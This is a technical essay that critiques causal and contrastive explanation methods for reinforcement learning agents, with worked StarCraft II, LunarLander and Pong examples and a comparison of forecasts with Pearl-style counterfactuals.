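An action influence model needs a separate equation for each action, fitted to the records of that action. Yu and colleagues point out that dividing the data this way is inefficient even when there are few actions, because each equation is fitted to only a fraction of the records and any patterns the actions share must be learned again for each one. It becomes impossible with continuous motor settings, which allow infinitely many actions, because the agent almost never repeats an action exactly and each equation would have about one record.

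Rounding the settings doesn't help much, because ten levels for each of four motors still make 10,000 combinations. With 14 variables, that means 140,000 equations by Yu and colleagues' way of counting. Treating each motor as one action would fit the "4" in the table, but the label on an arrow would then leave out how hard the motor pushes and in which direction, and the algorithm could name only one motor when all four are moving. The AAAI paper does not define a correct prediction for this task, so it's unclear what 57% means. All three regression methods scored within half a percentage point of one another, which suggests that the problem is the form of the model rather than how well the equations fit.

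Yu and colleagues' later model addresses this problem by making the action an input to the equation instead of a label on it. A single equation for the knee angle then takes both the motor settings and the state variables as inputs, and is fitted to every record, including those whose settings are only close to the ones in question.

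## How much of a causal chain an explanation should keep

A complete explanation lists every variable on an action's causal chain. In the StarCraft task the list is manageable, because no chain has more than four variables. In a much larger graph it could include dozens, which Madumal and colleagues expected to overwhelm the listener. They therefore defined a shorter version, the minimally complete explanation.

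### The rule and the reasons for it

The minimally complete explanation of an action consists of three groups of variables, each with its current value:

- the head node, which the action changes first
- the reward nodes at the end of the chain
- the immediate causes of the reward nodes, meaning every variable on the chain with an arrow straight into a reward node

From a single path of n variables, where n is at least 3, the rule keeps three and drops the other n − 3. Madumal and colleagues also summarize the rule as keeping the first and last arrows of the chain with the variables at both ends of each, but that would keep four variables on paths with more than three. The rule given here follows the formal definition.

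The explanation includes the rewards because they act as goals, which Madumal and colleagues consider the most important part of explaining an action. But a reward is just a number, and "to get 10 points" means little to a person, so the explanation also includes the reward's immediate causes. These describe the situation that earns the points, which a person can recognize as a goal. The agent may still be far from that goal when it acts, so the head node gives the immediate reason for the action.

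The argument about bare numbers doesn't fit the StarCraft graph very well. The reward nodes there are the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed, which anyone can understand as goals. Suppose someone added a node at the end of the graph for the reward in points. Destroyed units and buildings would become the immediate causes of the reward, and the number of the agent's own units would be in the middle of the chain. The explanation of building a depot would then leave out the army, even though the game, the agent and the action were the same.

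So the rule selects variables by their position in the graph, regardless of how strongly they affect the reward. It drops a variable in the middle of the chain even if its effect is large, and keeps one next to the reward even if it has almost no effect.

Nor is minimal completeness a score that anyone has measured. To judge an explanation by it, one checks whether the explanation contains the variables on the list and no others. If the explanation comes from a program that follows the definition, the answer is always yes. The check could catch a bug in the program, but passing it is no evidence that the explanation helped anyone. (In their experiment with people, Madumal and colleagues did collect ratings of completeness and sufficient detail, but these were the participants' opinions and had nothing to do with the definition.)

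### Goals and preconditions

Madumal and colleagues support the importance of goals by citing McClure and Hilton's 1997 paper *For You Can't Always Get What You Want: When Preconditions Are Better Explanations Than Goals*. As its title suggests, the paper is awkward support for a rule built around goals. A precondition is something that must be in place before an action is possible. If someone asks why a man bought a yacht, "he wanted to go sailing" gives his goal, and "he had won the lottery" gives a precondition. The precondition seems the better answer, since many people want to go sailing.

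In related experiments, people judged goals to be better explanations than preconditions for common events, but judged preconditions equal or better for extreme ones. They also saw the extreme events as less controllable, and the more controllable an event seemed, the better they judged a goal as its explanation. This evidence supports explaining routine, controllable actions by their goals, but not explaining every action that way.

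The StarCraft agent's preconditions for building barracks include enough minerals and at least one supply depot. Both the complete and the minimal explanation omit these preconditions, because they trace the causal chain only forward from the head node. The omission may not matter for a routine building, but it probably matters for an attack, whose result depends partly on the enemy. All of these experiments concerned human actions, though, and people may judge explanations of a program differently.

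### Three graphs

The longest chains in Madumal and colleagues' own StarCraft graph have only three levels, such as depots, own units and destroyed units, and the rule keeps all three. The minimally complete explanation is therefore identical to the complete one for all four actions, so the running example can't show whether shortening the explanation helps or harms.

Yu and colleagues have an example in which the rule does remove something. Their agent plays a smaller StarCraft II task, in which it has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible and gets a reward of 1 for each. At one point it builds supply depots. The complete explanation traces the consequences over four steps:

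1. The number of supply depots rises at once from 7 to 11.
2. After two steps, the number of barracks rises from 1 to 3.
3. After three steps, it rises from 3 to 6.
4. After four steps, the number of marines rises from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6.

The minimally complete explanation is that building supply depots will eventually raise the number of marines from 0 to 6 after four steps, for a reward of 6. It omits the barracks, although the agent needs a supply depot to build barracks and barracks to produce marines. Someone who doesn't know the game would not learn from this explanation how depots lead to marines.

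The sentence that Yu and colleagues print is even shorter than their definition allows. It omits the rise in depots, which is the head node and should stay. Restoring it would give "depots rise from 7 to 11, and marines rise from 0 to 6", which still leaves out the middle of the chain.

Omitting the step also makes the explanation harder to check. Yu and colleagues read the chain as showing that the agent builds depots to gain permission for barracks and to provide supplies for marines. But barracks require only one depot, and the agent already had seven, as well as one barracks, so it did not need more depots for permission. It may not have needed the supplies either. Each depot in StarCraft II makes room for eight marines, and the agent had no marines, so room was short only if workers had used up nearly all of it. A reader can notice this from the complete explanation, but not from the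 minimal one, and start to doubt that the new depots did much for the marines.

With many rewards, by contrast, the rule barely shortens the chain. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, Yu and colleagues found that the chains became complicated if they included every reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) splits the reward in this task into eight parts: crashing, landing safely, fuel for the main engine, fuel for the side engines, tilt, leg contact with the ground, distance from the landing pad, and speed.

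Yu and colleagues describe the lander with seven state variables. Six of them (two for position, two for velocity, the angle and the leg contact) feed directly into one of these rewards, so they count as immediate causes. The seventh, angular velocity, counts as a head node because firing an engine changes it first. A minimally complete explanation covering the whole reward would therefore include all seven.

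The chain that Yu and colleagues present is readable because they restricted it to two rewards, one for getting closer to the target and one for reducing the tilt. Their method lets the listener choose which rewards to include. Restricting the rewards shortened this chain much more than the rule about first and last links did.

### A listener about whom nothing is known

Madumal and colleagues accept that the right balance between a complete explanation and a minimal one depends on what the listener already knows. They assume they have no information about the listener's knowledge, so they apply the same rule to everyone, but they suggest that other rules could take it into account.

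A rule that ignores the listener can still suit some listeners much better than others. The short explanation of the depots works for an experienced player, who can fill in the barracks, but not for a beginner. Anyone who has just watched the agent build a depot already knows that it has one more depot, so the head node adds nothing for them. The rule keeps what is visible on the screen and drops what a beginner is most likely not to know. When the listener is unknown, it is hard to see why the middle of the chain should be the part to cut.

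The computer scientist Leake (1991) argued more generally that criteria that ignore context either fix in advance what an explanation is for or treat all valid explanations as equivalent. In the marine example, different people might need different parts of the chain, so no single way of shortening it would suit them all. A viewer trying to predict the agent's next move needs the barracks, since the agent builds those next. A developer who suspects that the agent builds too many depots needs the figures 7 and 11. Someone checking whether the designers chose a sensible reward may need only the end of the chain.

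### Explanations that prove the action was better

Madumal and colleagues' rule shortens an explanation without guaranteeing anything about what remains. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) had already proposed a method with a guarantee in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*. They call an explanation sufficient if it proves that the recommended action is optimal, and minimal if it does so with the fewest possible statements.

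The statements concern how often the agent can expect to reach a rewarding situation. Let λᵢ be the expected number of times that the agent reaches situation i if it takes the recommended action and acts optimally afterward, with later visits discounted. Let rᵢ be the reward there. The value of the action is then the sum of the terms λᵢrᵢ. An explanation includes some of these terms and omits the rest, and the program assumes the worst about every omitted one by replacing its reward with the lowest possible value, mᵢ:

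V(explanation) = (sum of λᵢrᵢ over the included terms) + (sum of λᵢmᵢ over the omitted terms)

The explanation is sufficient if this total still exceeds the value of every other action. To find the shortest sufficient explanation, the program includes terms in order of how much each would add to the total, largest first, until the total is high enough.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for winning a battle and 0 for losing it. It also gets 2 points if its base survives and −1 if it doesn't. If it builds a depot now, it can expect 0.9 wins and 0.1 losses, and it can expect its base to survive 0.8 times and fall 0.2 times. Building the depot is therefore worth 9 + 0 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 10.4 points, and the next-best action is worth 7.

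An explanation could include only the wins, which contribute 9. For the base, the program then assumes −1 in both cases, which adds −0.8 − 0.2 = −1. The total of 8 is more than the next-best action's 7, so a single statement is enough: building a depot is likely to lead to a won battle about 0.9 times. If the next-best action were worth 9, the explanation would also have to include the surviving base.

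Khan and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was advising students on which courses to take, where an explanation could have up to four terms. Of 182 explanations, 134 needed one term and 48 needed two. The other was prompting people with dementia as they wash their hands, with explanations meant for the caregiver. There were 19 possible terms, and no explanation needed more than six across 382 random starting states. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best, which makes sense because a close decision takes more evidence to settle.

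But a proof isn't necessarily easy to understand. One of the course explanations is that a pair of courses is likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", which is as high as for any other choice. Khan and colleagues showed 37 students three such explanations each, and in 59% of the 111 cases the students could understand the explanation without further information. In 26 cases the students disagreed with the recommendation at first, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of them. Students also kept asking why one choice was better than another, especially when they had preferred the other one.

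The students wanted a contrast. A minimal sufficient explanation needn't meet the difference condition, because it can include a term for being large even if a rival action does nearly as well on that term. Khan and colleagues extended their program to show the same terms for the student's preferred action, but the student still had to work out the difference.

Juozapaitis and colleagues first compute the difference between two actions and then shorten it. They split the reward into meaningful types, and the agent learns a separate estimate of the long-run reward of each type for every action. An action's overall value is the sum of its estimates. For two actions a and b, subtracting b's estimates from a's gives one difference per type. Positive differences are reasons for a, and negative ones are reasons for b.

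The invented figures below compare firing a lander's main engine with doing nothing.

| Reward type | Fire engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing | −10 | −16 | +6 |
| Speed | −4 | −9 | +5 |
| Distance from pad | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| Tilt | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Fuel | −9 | −2 | −7 |
| Total | −14 | −19 | +5 |

The reasons against firing add up to 1 + 7 = 8. The explanation must contain the fewest positive reasons that together exceed 8. Crashing alone gives 6, which is too little, but crashing and speed together give 11, so the explanation can leave out distance from the pad.

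A second calculation picks the negative reasons needed to show why both positive ones were necessary. Without speed, the smaller positive reason, only the 6 from crashing would remain. The explanation includes the fewest negative reasons that add up to more than 6. Fuel exceeds 6 by itself, so the explanation also leaves out tilt. The resulting explanation is that the agent fired the engine because of crashing and speed, despite the fuel.

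This explanation guarantees that a's total is higher than b's, even if a listener ignores all the positive reasons it omits. It is usually shorter than Khan and colleagues' version, as Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, because it uses the agent's own estimates of the disadvantages instead of assuming the worst. It also has to show only that a beats b, not that a beats every other action.

Both guarantees depend on the numbers used to compute them. Khan and colleagues calculate theirs from a full model of the task, which a model-free agent doesn't have. Juozapaitis and colleagues' agents learn their estimates, which can be wrong. In one test, an agent in a grid world stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall instead of taking it. Its learning algorithm, an earlier one called HRA, estimated each type of reward as if the agent would pursue only that type from then on.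 Taking the treasure would end the run, but by these estimates, walking into the wall left both the treasure and some gold within reach. A minimal sufficient explanation based on them would present the wall as the better choice, which would correctly explain why the agent chose it but be wrong about the rewards that would follow.

Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that updates every type's estimate assuming that the agent will next take the action with the best total. They prove that the estimates become correct in the long run when the agent stores them in a table, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

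In LunarLander, their explanations also showed that speed and distance from the pad were the decisive reasons near the landing pad, where one would expect avoiding a crash to matter most. The designers added those rewards only as hints to speed up learning. A minimally complete explanation would have listed the crash penalty alongside the hints without showing which mattered more.

Reward decomposition can show that firing the engine is better for speed and crashing, but not through which variables it has that effect. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly class Madumal and colleagues' method as one that contrasts outcomes and Juozapaitis and colleagues' as one that contrasts objectives. A program could combine the two by first finding the decisive rewards and then tracing causal chains only to those, which would help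 with the crowded LunarLander graph.

### "Minimally complete" in plan explanation

The term "minimally complete explanation" already had another meaning when Madumal and colleagues adopted it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, use it for explanations of a robot's plan to a person who has a mistaken model of what the robot's actions require and do. A plan that is optimal in the robot's own model can look wasteful in the person's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model.

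An explanation is complete if the plan has the lowest possible cost in the corrected model, so that the person can find no better alternative. It is minimally complete if no other complete explanation has fewer corrections.

In one example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. It plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A person doesn't see why it tucks its arm. The person's model lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Telling them the first fact is enough, because the robot's plan is then the best one in their model too.

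That one correction may no longer be enough if the person learns more. Suppose they later find out that moving also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so the plan now seems likely to fail. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. A monotonic explanation here would also include the arm's effect on the torso, so it needs one more correction but gives a stronger guarantee. Madumal and colleagues' definition has no equivalent, since it doesn't cover what the listener may learn next.

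The guarantee depends on knowing the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues take this model as given, but admit that in practice the robot would have to learn it. They also assume that the person can plan as well as the robot. Madumal and colleagues instead assume that nothing is known about the listener, so an explanation can be minimally complete by one definition and have no connection with the other definition. Even when the listener is known, the number of corrections is a crude measure of difficulty. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book on this approach, treats an explanation's length as only a first approximation of its complexity.

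### Soundness, completeness and letting the listener choose

Whether people are better off with less explanation is partly an empirical question. In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied how explanations affect people's mental models of an intelligent agent (their understanding of how it works). They distinguished soundness, or telling nothing but the truth, from completeness, or telling the whole truth. An explanation can have more or less of each, and neither guarantees that the agent's action was a good one.

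The toy agent builds a depot when it has the money and sees at least two of three signs of crowding. The explanation "It built a depot because the army was near its limit" is sound but incomplete, since it omits the money and the other signs. "It builds a depot when it has the money and sees any one of the three signs" includes all the variables but is unsound, because one sign isn't enough.

Kulesza and colleagues found that completeness mattered more than soundness. Adding certain types of information improved people's mental models and, to the researchers' surprise, made people think the explanations were more worth the effort of reading. This is a problem for Madumal and colleagues' rule, which shortens explanations by making them less complete. But Kulesza and colleagues were interested in people who need to correct an agent's mistakes, who may have more patience than someone watching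 a game.

Kulesza and colleagues later advised people explaining AI to non-experts to be sound and complete without overwhelming them, and to explain iteratively. A recent study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, gives some support for explaining in stages, though it is only indirect evidence about agents because it tested explanations of the data behind an AI system. Participants who could open the details step by step took in much more content than those who got a summary, yet reported a similar mental load. Participants who got all the details at once didn't consistently do better than the summary groups at criticizing what they had read. People preferred the summaries because they felt comfortable, but the researchers warn that this doesn't mean the summaries were adequate.

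An explanation of an agent could work in the same way. The program could start with the marines and the reward, and show the barracks and the seven existing depots to any viewer who asks how one leads to the other. It would then not need an estimate of what the viewer knows.

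## Building the chain of the action not taken

Answering a "why not" question requires a second causal chain, for the action the agent did not take (the foil). Madumal and colleagues calculate this chain's values by filling in the causal model as if the agent had taken the foil, then compare them with the actual values.

### The definitions and the published example

The filled-in model is called the counterfactual instantiation. For a foil b, the program gives every variable that comes before b in the graph its current value. It then uses the structural equations to calculate new values along b's causal chain, starting with the head node and ending with the rewards. If b is "build barracks", the number of workers comes before the action and stays at 12. The numbers of barracks, own units, destroyed units and destroyed buildings come after it, so the program recalculates them.

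As in a complete explanation, the later arrows on this chain belong to other actions. Working forward therefore means assuming that the agent later trains marines and attacks, but the definition does not specify when or how often.

Next, the program produces a minimally complete explanation of each action, using the actual values for a and the counterfactual instantiation for b. Write X = x for the explanation of a and Y = y for the explanation of b. The minimally complete contrastive explanation then has three parts:

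(X′ = x′, Y′ = y′, X_r = x_r)

Here X′ = x′ is the part of a's explanation that differs from b's, Y′ = y′ is the part of b's explanation that it is contrasted with, and X_r = x_r gives the rewards on a's chain.

The published example is the question of why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks, for which Madumal and colleagues give these values:

| Variable | Actual case | Counterfactual case |
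|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Own units | 22 | 22 |
| Destroyed units | 10 | 10 |
| Destroyed buildings | 7 | 7 |

Only the number of depots differs, so the contrastive explanation consists of depots = 1, depots = 3, and the two rewards, 10 destroyed units and 7 destroyed buildings. A template turns this into the reply that a depot is "more desirable" because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The template drops the figures 1 and 3, which are the most informative part, so the viewer can't tell that the agent was two depots short of some target.

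### Where the example departs from the definitions

Madumal and colleagues correctly list the chain for barracks, which does not include depots. The graph has no arrow from barracks to depots, so simulating "build barracks" cannot raise the number of depots from 1 to 3.

The unchanged number of barracks is also odd, since building another should raise it from 2 to 3. The equation for barracks depends only on the number of workers, so it might return 2 for 12 workers, which would leave the units and the destruction unchanged too. But the simulation would then wrongly show that building barracks changes nothing, because of a fault in the equation.

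The 3 probably comes from the equation for building depots, the action the agent took. Madumal and colleagues write that the explanation needs the "optimal/maximum value" of the number of depots at that moment. This equation would supply such a value, because it takes the number of workers, 12, and returns the number of depots that usually goes with it. If the 3 does come from this equation, it is a target for building depots and is unrelated to what building barracks would have led to.

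The number of own units supports reading the counterfactual column as the present moment with a single number replaced by its target. If the agent had three depots and time to use them, it would have room for more marines. Extra depots should increase the army, because otherwise the agent would have had no reason to build one. The invented equation from earlier, own units = 2 + 8 × depots + 6 × barracks, would give 2 + 24 + 12 = 38 units, but the table still has 22.

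The foil therefore plays no part in the answer, even though the argument for contrastive explanation was that a different foil can require a different answer. If the viewer had asked "why not attack?", the target for depots would still have been 3, and the program would presumably have produced the same sentence.

An earlier version of the paper has an example that makes better use of the foil. Madumal and colleagues have the agent train marines, and the question is again why it did not build barracks. The program answers that the number of barracks is 2, "which is optimal", and that training marines is more desirable because it gives the agent more units. This answer cites the foil's own head node, and the number it gives is a real reason not to build barracks. Targets were already part of the method in this version, which also ranks candidate explanations by how far their variables are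 from their optimal values, on the theory that the most surprising fact best resolves the viewer's confusion.

Combining the two examples would give a better answer than either alone. The combined answer would be that the agent had one depot where it usually has three, but already had its usual two barracks. This kind of answer would change if the viewer asked about attacking instead.

### The sign in the formula

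The rule for comparing the two explanations has a separate problem. In words, Madumal and colleagues explain only what differs between the actual case and the counterfactual one. In symbols, they choose the largest X′ for which

(X′ = x′) ∩ (Y′ = y′) ≠ ∅

This formula requires the two sides to have something in common.

With the values from the table, the explanation of the depot contains depots = 1, own units = 22, destroyed units = 10 and destroyed buildings = 7. The explanation of the barracks contains barracks = 2 and the same last three items. The three shared items satisfy the formula whatever else X′ contains. Since X′ has to be as large as possible, it contains all four items, and the rule removes nothing. If the two explanations had no item in common, the formula could not hold, so there would be no contrastive explanation.

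Madumal and colleagues cite Miller (2018) for this step but reverse its condition. *Contrastive Explanation* requires the intersection to be empty, and explains this as "there are no common events". The reversal appears in both the earlier version and the published version of Madumal and colleagues' paper, so it isn't a printer's error.

Correcting the sign doesn't fix the example. Miller's contrastive causes use the same variables on both sides. The two chains share own units, destroyed units and destroyed buildings, and all three have equal values in the table. The barracks chain doesn't include depots, so there is no difference left to cite. To get the published answer, the program has to compare the values of the depot chain's variables in the two columns. This compares one chain in two states, whereas Madumal and colleagues describe comparing two chains.

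### What would follow, and when b would be better

These mismatches arise because someone who says "why not b?" might be asking either what would follow if the agent did b now or in what state b would have been the better choice. The formal definition of the counterfactual instantiation fits the first question, because it keeps the present state and simulates b forward. Madumal and colleagues' informal explanation fits the second, because it describes the counterfactual instantiation as the "optimal" conditions for selecting b.

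A why-not question about the coffee robot can have very different answers. Suppose the day is dry, the robot sets out without the umbrella, and the user asks why it did not get the umbrella first. One answer is that getting it would have delayed the coffee by a step and kept the robot no drier. Another is that the umbrella would have been the better choice if it had been raining. Rain can't appear as a difference in the forecast of consequences, because the weather is the same whether or not the robot gets the umbrella. Under Miller's definition, rain can be the difference only if the model's builder makes it an endogenous variable, since interventions apply only to those variables.

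The two answers also suit different people. Someone who thinks building barracks would have been a good move wants to know what the agent would have gained or lost by it, while someone trying to predict the agent needs to know which change in the state would have changed its choice.

An action influence model is built for the question about consequences, so it has equations for how actions affect depots, barracks and armies, but none for how the agent chooses an action. The rule from the prediction test, which picks the action with the largest gap between predicted and current values, could stand in for such an equation. But with the invented equation for units, the rule doesn't support the published example. At three depots and two barracks, the predicted army is 38 and the current one is 22. That gap of 16 would probably be the largest, so the rule would pick "train marines", and the agent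 would not build barracks in the state shown in the counterfactual column.

A more direct check is to run the trained policy on an altered state. Miller proves that if an answer contains all the contrastive causes that are consistent with one another, then switching them to their foil values makes the foil happen and the fact not happen. For the StarCraft agent, this means changing the number of depots to 3 in the policy's input and seeing whether the agent now builds barracks. Anyone who has the policy can do this, even if it is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Madumal and colleagues' definitions don't include such a check.

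Their second paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, loosely redefines the counterfactual instantiation as the values that could have resulted from b, which fits the question about consequences. Its actual "why not" answers instead concern the agent's choice, and are based on the changes that would lead a decision tree imitating the agent to choose b.

### Comparing two futures

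Yu and colleagues' contrastive explanation covers only consequences. It compares two trajectories, which are step-by-step records of states, actions and rewards. One starts with a, and the other starts from the same state with b. A learned model of the environment simulates what follows b, and the agent's ordinary policy chooses every action after the first.

Each trajectory gives a minimally complete explanation. The contrastive explanation then consists of:

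1. every variable in a's explanation that is missing from b's or has a different value there
2. every variable in b's explanation that is missing from a's or has a different value there
3. the reward variables on a's chain

This fixes the problem with the sign. It also covers variables that are on only one of the two chains, such as depots and barracks.

The following example uses invented numbers, which don't come from the earlier equation for units. The agent starts with one depot and two barracks, and destroyed units are the only reward. If it builds depots, it will have 2 depots, then 30 units, and will destroy 14 enemy units. If it builds barracks, it will have 3 barracks, then 23 units, and will destroy 10. The minimally complete explanations are:

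- for depots: depots = 2, own units = 30, destroyed units = 14
- for barracks: barracks = 3, own units = 23, destroyed units = 10

Depots appear only in the explanation for depots, and barracks only in the explanation for barracks, so both stay. Own units appear in both with different values, as do destroyed units, so they stay too. The contrastive explanation is therefore:

- from the actual action: depots = 2, own units = 30, destroyed units = 14
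- from the alternative: barracks = 3, own units = 23, destroyed units = 10
- reward: destroyed units = 14

The agent built a second depot rather than a third barracks because it could then expect to have an army of 30 instead of 23 and to destroy 14 enemy units instead of 10. This answer is much better than the published sentence about having more supply depots because it tells the viewer the size of the benefit and the step that leads to it.

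The example departs from Yu and colleagues' definition in one way, by using the head node in Madumal and colleagues' sense, with its value after the change. Yu and colleagues use "heading variables", the state variables at the start of the chain, before the action has had any effect. Both trajectories start from the same state, so a heading variable that appears in both explanations always has the same value and drops out of the contrast. A heading variable that appears only in the explanation for depots would stay, but as "depots = 1". Taken literally, the definition would omit the second depot and the third barracks.

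Even with that change, the raw output needs some editing. The definition sets 2 depots against 3 barracks, and a reader could easily take the larger number as a point in favor of barracks. It would be clearer to look up each variable in both trajectories:

| Variable | If the agent builds depots | If it builds barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Supply depots | 2 | 1 |
| Barracks | 2 | 3 |
| Own units | 30 | 23 |
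| Destroyed units | 14 | 10 |

Now every row is a difference between like and like, as in Miller's definition.

The third part of the definition can bring back variables that don't differ between the two cases. Suppose destroyed buildings also count as a reward, and the agent destroys 7 of them in both trajectories. The comparison drops this variable, but the third part adds it back because it is a reward on the chain for depots. The same happens in Madumal and colleagues' example, where the explanation includes both rewards even though their values are equal in the two cases. Mentioning such rewards can usefully remind a viewer of the agent's goal, but a reward that is the same either way cannot explain the choice.

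How much the comparison removes also depends on the type of variable, because Yu and colleagues set no minimum size for a difference. Two armies may well have exactly 22 units each, but two simulated flights in LunarLander will almost never have exactly the same speed or angle. Nearly every LunarLander variable would therefore count as different, and the viewer would get two explanations side by side, which Miller objects to in other systems. A program could avoid this by ignoring differences too small to affect the reward noticeably.

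The length of the simulation also matters. In Yu and colleagues' marine-building example, the first marines and the first reward appear after four steps, so a three-step simulation would show no benefit from the depots. In a long simulation, however, the policy chooses every action after the first, so an agent that prefers depots may be forced to build barracks on the first step and then build a depot on the second. The foil then only delays the depot, and the reward lost may be tiny even if a strategy based on barracks would be a disaster. A viewer who had the whole strategy in mind needs a different simulation. The same choice between testing one action and testing a whole strategy arises in methods that compare whole trajectories by reward.

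### Forecasts and counterfactuals

Both groups of researchers call the foil's values counterfactual, which fits everyday usage because the foil didn't happen. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, uses the word more strictly. His hierarchy has three layers, seeing, doing and imagining, which Bareinboim and colleagues write as follows. The StarCraft questions are this report's own illustrations.

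- **Association, P(y | x).** When the agent built barracks in the past, how large was its army a few minutes later?
- **Intervention, P(y | do(x)).** If someone makes the agent build barracks now, how large an army can they expect?
- **Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′).** The agent built a depot and ended up with 18 units. How many would it have had if it had built barracks?

In the last expression, x′ and y′ are the action and outcome that actually occurred, and y_x is the outcome that x would have produced. Bareinboim and colleagues explain the difference with a driving example. Whether braking hard will avoid an accident is a question about an intervention, while whether braking hard prevented an accident is a counterfactual question, because it assumes that the driver braked and no accident followed. They place "why" questions on the counterfactual level.

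Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use what actually happened to infer the values of the exogenous variables, including noise, which means the chance influences that the other variables don't account for.
2. **Action.** Change the model so that the agent does b.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the equations again, using the exogenous values from the abduction step.

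A forecast of what b would lead to needs only the last two steps. It starts from the state at the time of the decision and either averages over the noise or assumes a typical value for it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the enemy raids the agent's base, whichever building the agent chooses. Without a raid, the agent ends up with 30 units if it builds a depot and 23 if it builds barracks. A raid costs it 12 units if it built a depot, but only 2 if it built barracks, because the extra barracks lets it replace most of its losses. These numbers are invented too. With R = 1 for a raid and R = 0 for none, the equations are:

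own units after building a depot = 30 − 12R

own units after building barracks = 23 − 2R

| Case | Depot | Barracks | Depot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No raid (70%) | 30 | 23 | +7 |
| Raid (30%) | 18 | 21 | −3 |
| Average | 26.4 | 22.4 | +4 |

The agent builds a depot and ends up with 18 units. In the abduction step, solving 30 − 12R = 18 gives R = 1, so there was a raid. The action step replaces the depot equation with the one for barracks. The prediction step then gives 23 − 2 = 21 units, so barracks would have left the agent with 3 more units on this occasion. The interventional forecast is 22.4 units with barracks and 26.4 with a depot, a difference of 4 in the depot's favor. Both results are correct, because only the first takes into account that a raid happened.

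Holding the raid fixed is right only because the choice of building doesn't affect it. If the enemy raids whenever its scouts see new barracks, the raid is a consequence of the action, and the prediction step has to recalculate it.

Madumal and colleagues use equations with no noise term. They observe that filling in every state variable makes the exogenous variables irrelevant. This is true for describing the present state, but chance can still affect what happens next. An equation fitted by ordinary regression returns an average for the situation, so simulating b with it gives a forecast at the level of intervention. The result may even be closer to an association, because the equation for b has the same problem as the clinic's records.

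Yu and colleagues' equations give a probability distribution for each variable, but to produce an explanation, their program simulates the most likely trajectory. In the example, that trajectory has no raid, so the comparison is 30 units against 23. When chance events repeat, the most likely trajectory can be unrepresentative. If a raid has a 30% chance at each of four steps, the most likely sequence has no raid, but its probability is only 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

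Their method also allows a less obvious error. For the action the agent took, the program can use the recorded trajectory, if available, instead of a simulated one. In the example, it would then compare the actual 18 units with a simulated 23 for barracks, and the depot would seem to have left the agent 5 units worse off. The depot is ahead by 4 in the forecast and behind by 3 in the counterfactual, so this figure matches neither. The comparison is misleading because the actual run had bad luck and the simulated one had ordinary luck. Simulating both sides avoids this, but gives a forecast. To get the counterfactual, the program would have to keep the recorded run and put the same raid into the barracks simulation.

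We can't always know what to hold fixed. Suppose that in a second model, an agent's luck with a depot is independent of the luck it would have had with barracks. The army still has 30 or 18 units after a depot, and 23 or 21 after barracks, with the same probabilities as before. But seeing 18 units no longer helps us estimate the result with barracks, so the best estimate is the average, 22.4, instead of 21. Experiments that measure only army sizes can't distinguish the two models, even with a million games and randomly assigned buildings, because each game shows the result of only one building. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of the mechanism, for instance that the same raid would have come either way. Yu and colleagues' distributions don't contain this information, so a program that used them for counterfactuals would need a further assumption.

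The problem doesn't arise in Miller's definition because he evaluates the fact and the foil in the same context, meaning the same values of the exogenous variables. This makes his definition counterfactual in Pearl's sense. But he assumes the explainer already has the model and the context. A program that observes a game has to infer the context, and neither Madumal and colleagues' definitions nor Yu and colleagues' include a step for that.

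In a task without chance or hidden information, the forecast and the counterfactual agree, because the present state and the action determine everything that follows. In the full game of StarCraft II, an unseen enemy army affects the outcome much as noise does. A raid a minute later is evidence that the army was already nearby when the agent chose its building. If the viewer asks as soon as the agent starts the depot, nothing has happened yet to suggest a raid, so a forecast is the best available answer.

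The forecast is arguably the better explanation of a choice, even after the raid. The agent had to choose without knowing whether the enemy would come, and given what it could know, the depot would leave it with 4 more units on average. Barracks would in fact have left the agent with 3 more units, but telling a viewer this would make a sensible decision look like a mistake. The counterfactual is the right answer for a viewer who has just watched the agent lose a battle and wants to know whether building the depot caused the loss.

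## Explaining the agent's choice and the later action it enables

A forecast of where each action leads can justify an agent's choice without explaining it. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and colleagues raise this objection to their own first model. Its structural equations describe the environment, not the policy, so they can show that an action was a good idea but not why the agent took it. The model was meant to explain behavior using knowledge of how actions influence the environment, which works only if the agent's choices depend on the same things as the rewards in the graph.

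### Right actions for wrong reasons

In the video game Pong, an agent can play well for bad reasons. Two players each move a paddle up and down to hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is nearly always at the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that trained agents can learn to position their own paddle based on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This earns high scores as long as the opponent behaves as usual. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent missed a ball that was still visible.

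In an action influence graph for Pong, moving up would change the height of the agent's paddle, which affects whether the agent returns the ball, which affects the score. An agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent would get the same explanation: they moved up to return the ball and score. This correctly describes why moving up was a good idea for both agents. But a viewer who took it as the second agent's reason for moving up would wrongly expect that agent to play well even when the opponent is hidden.

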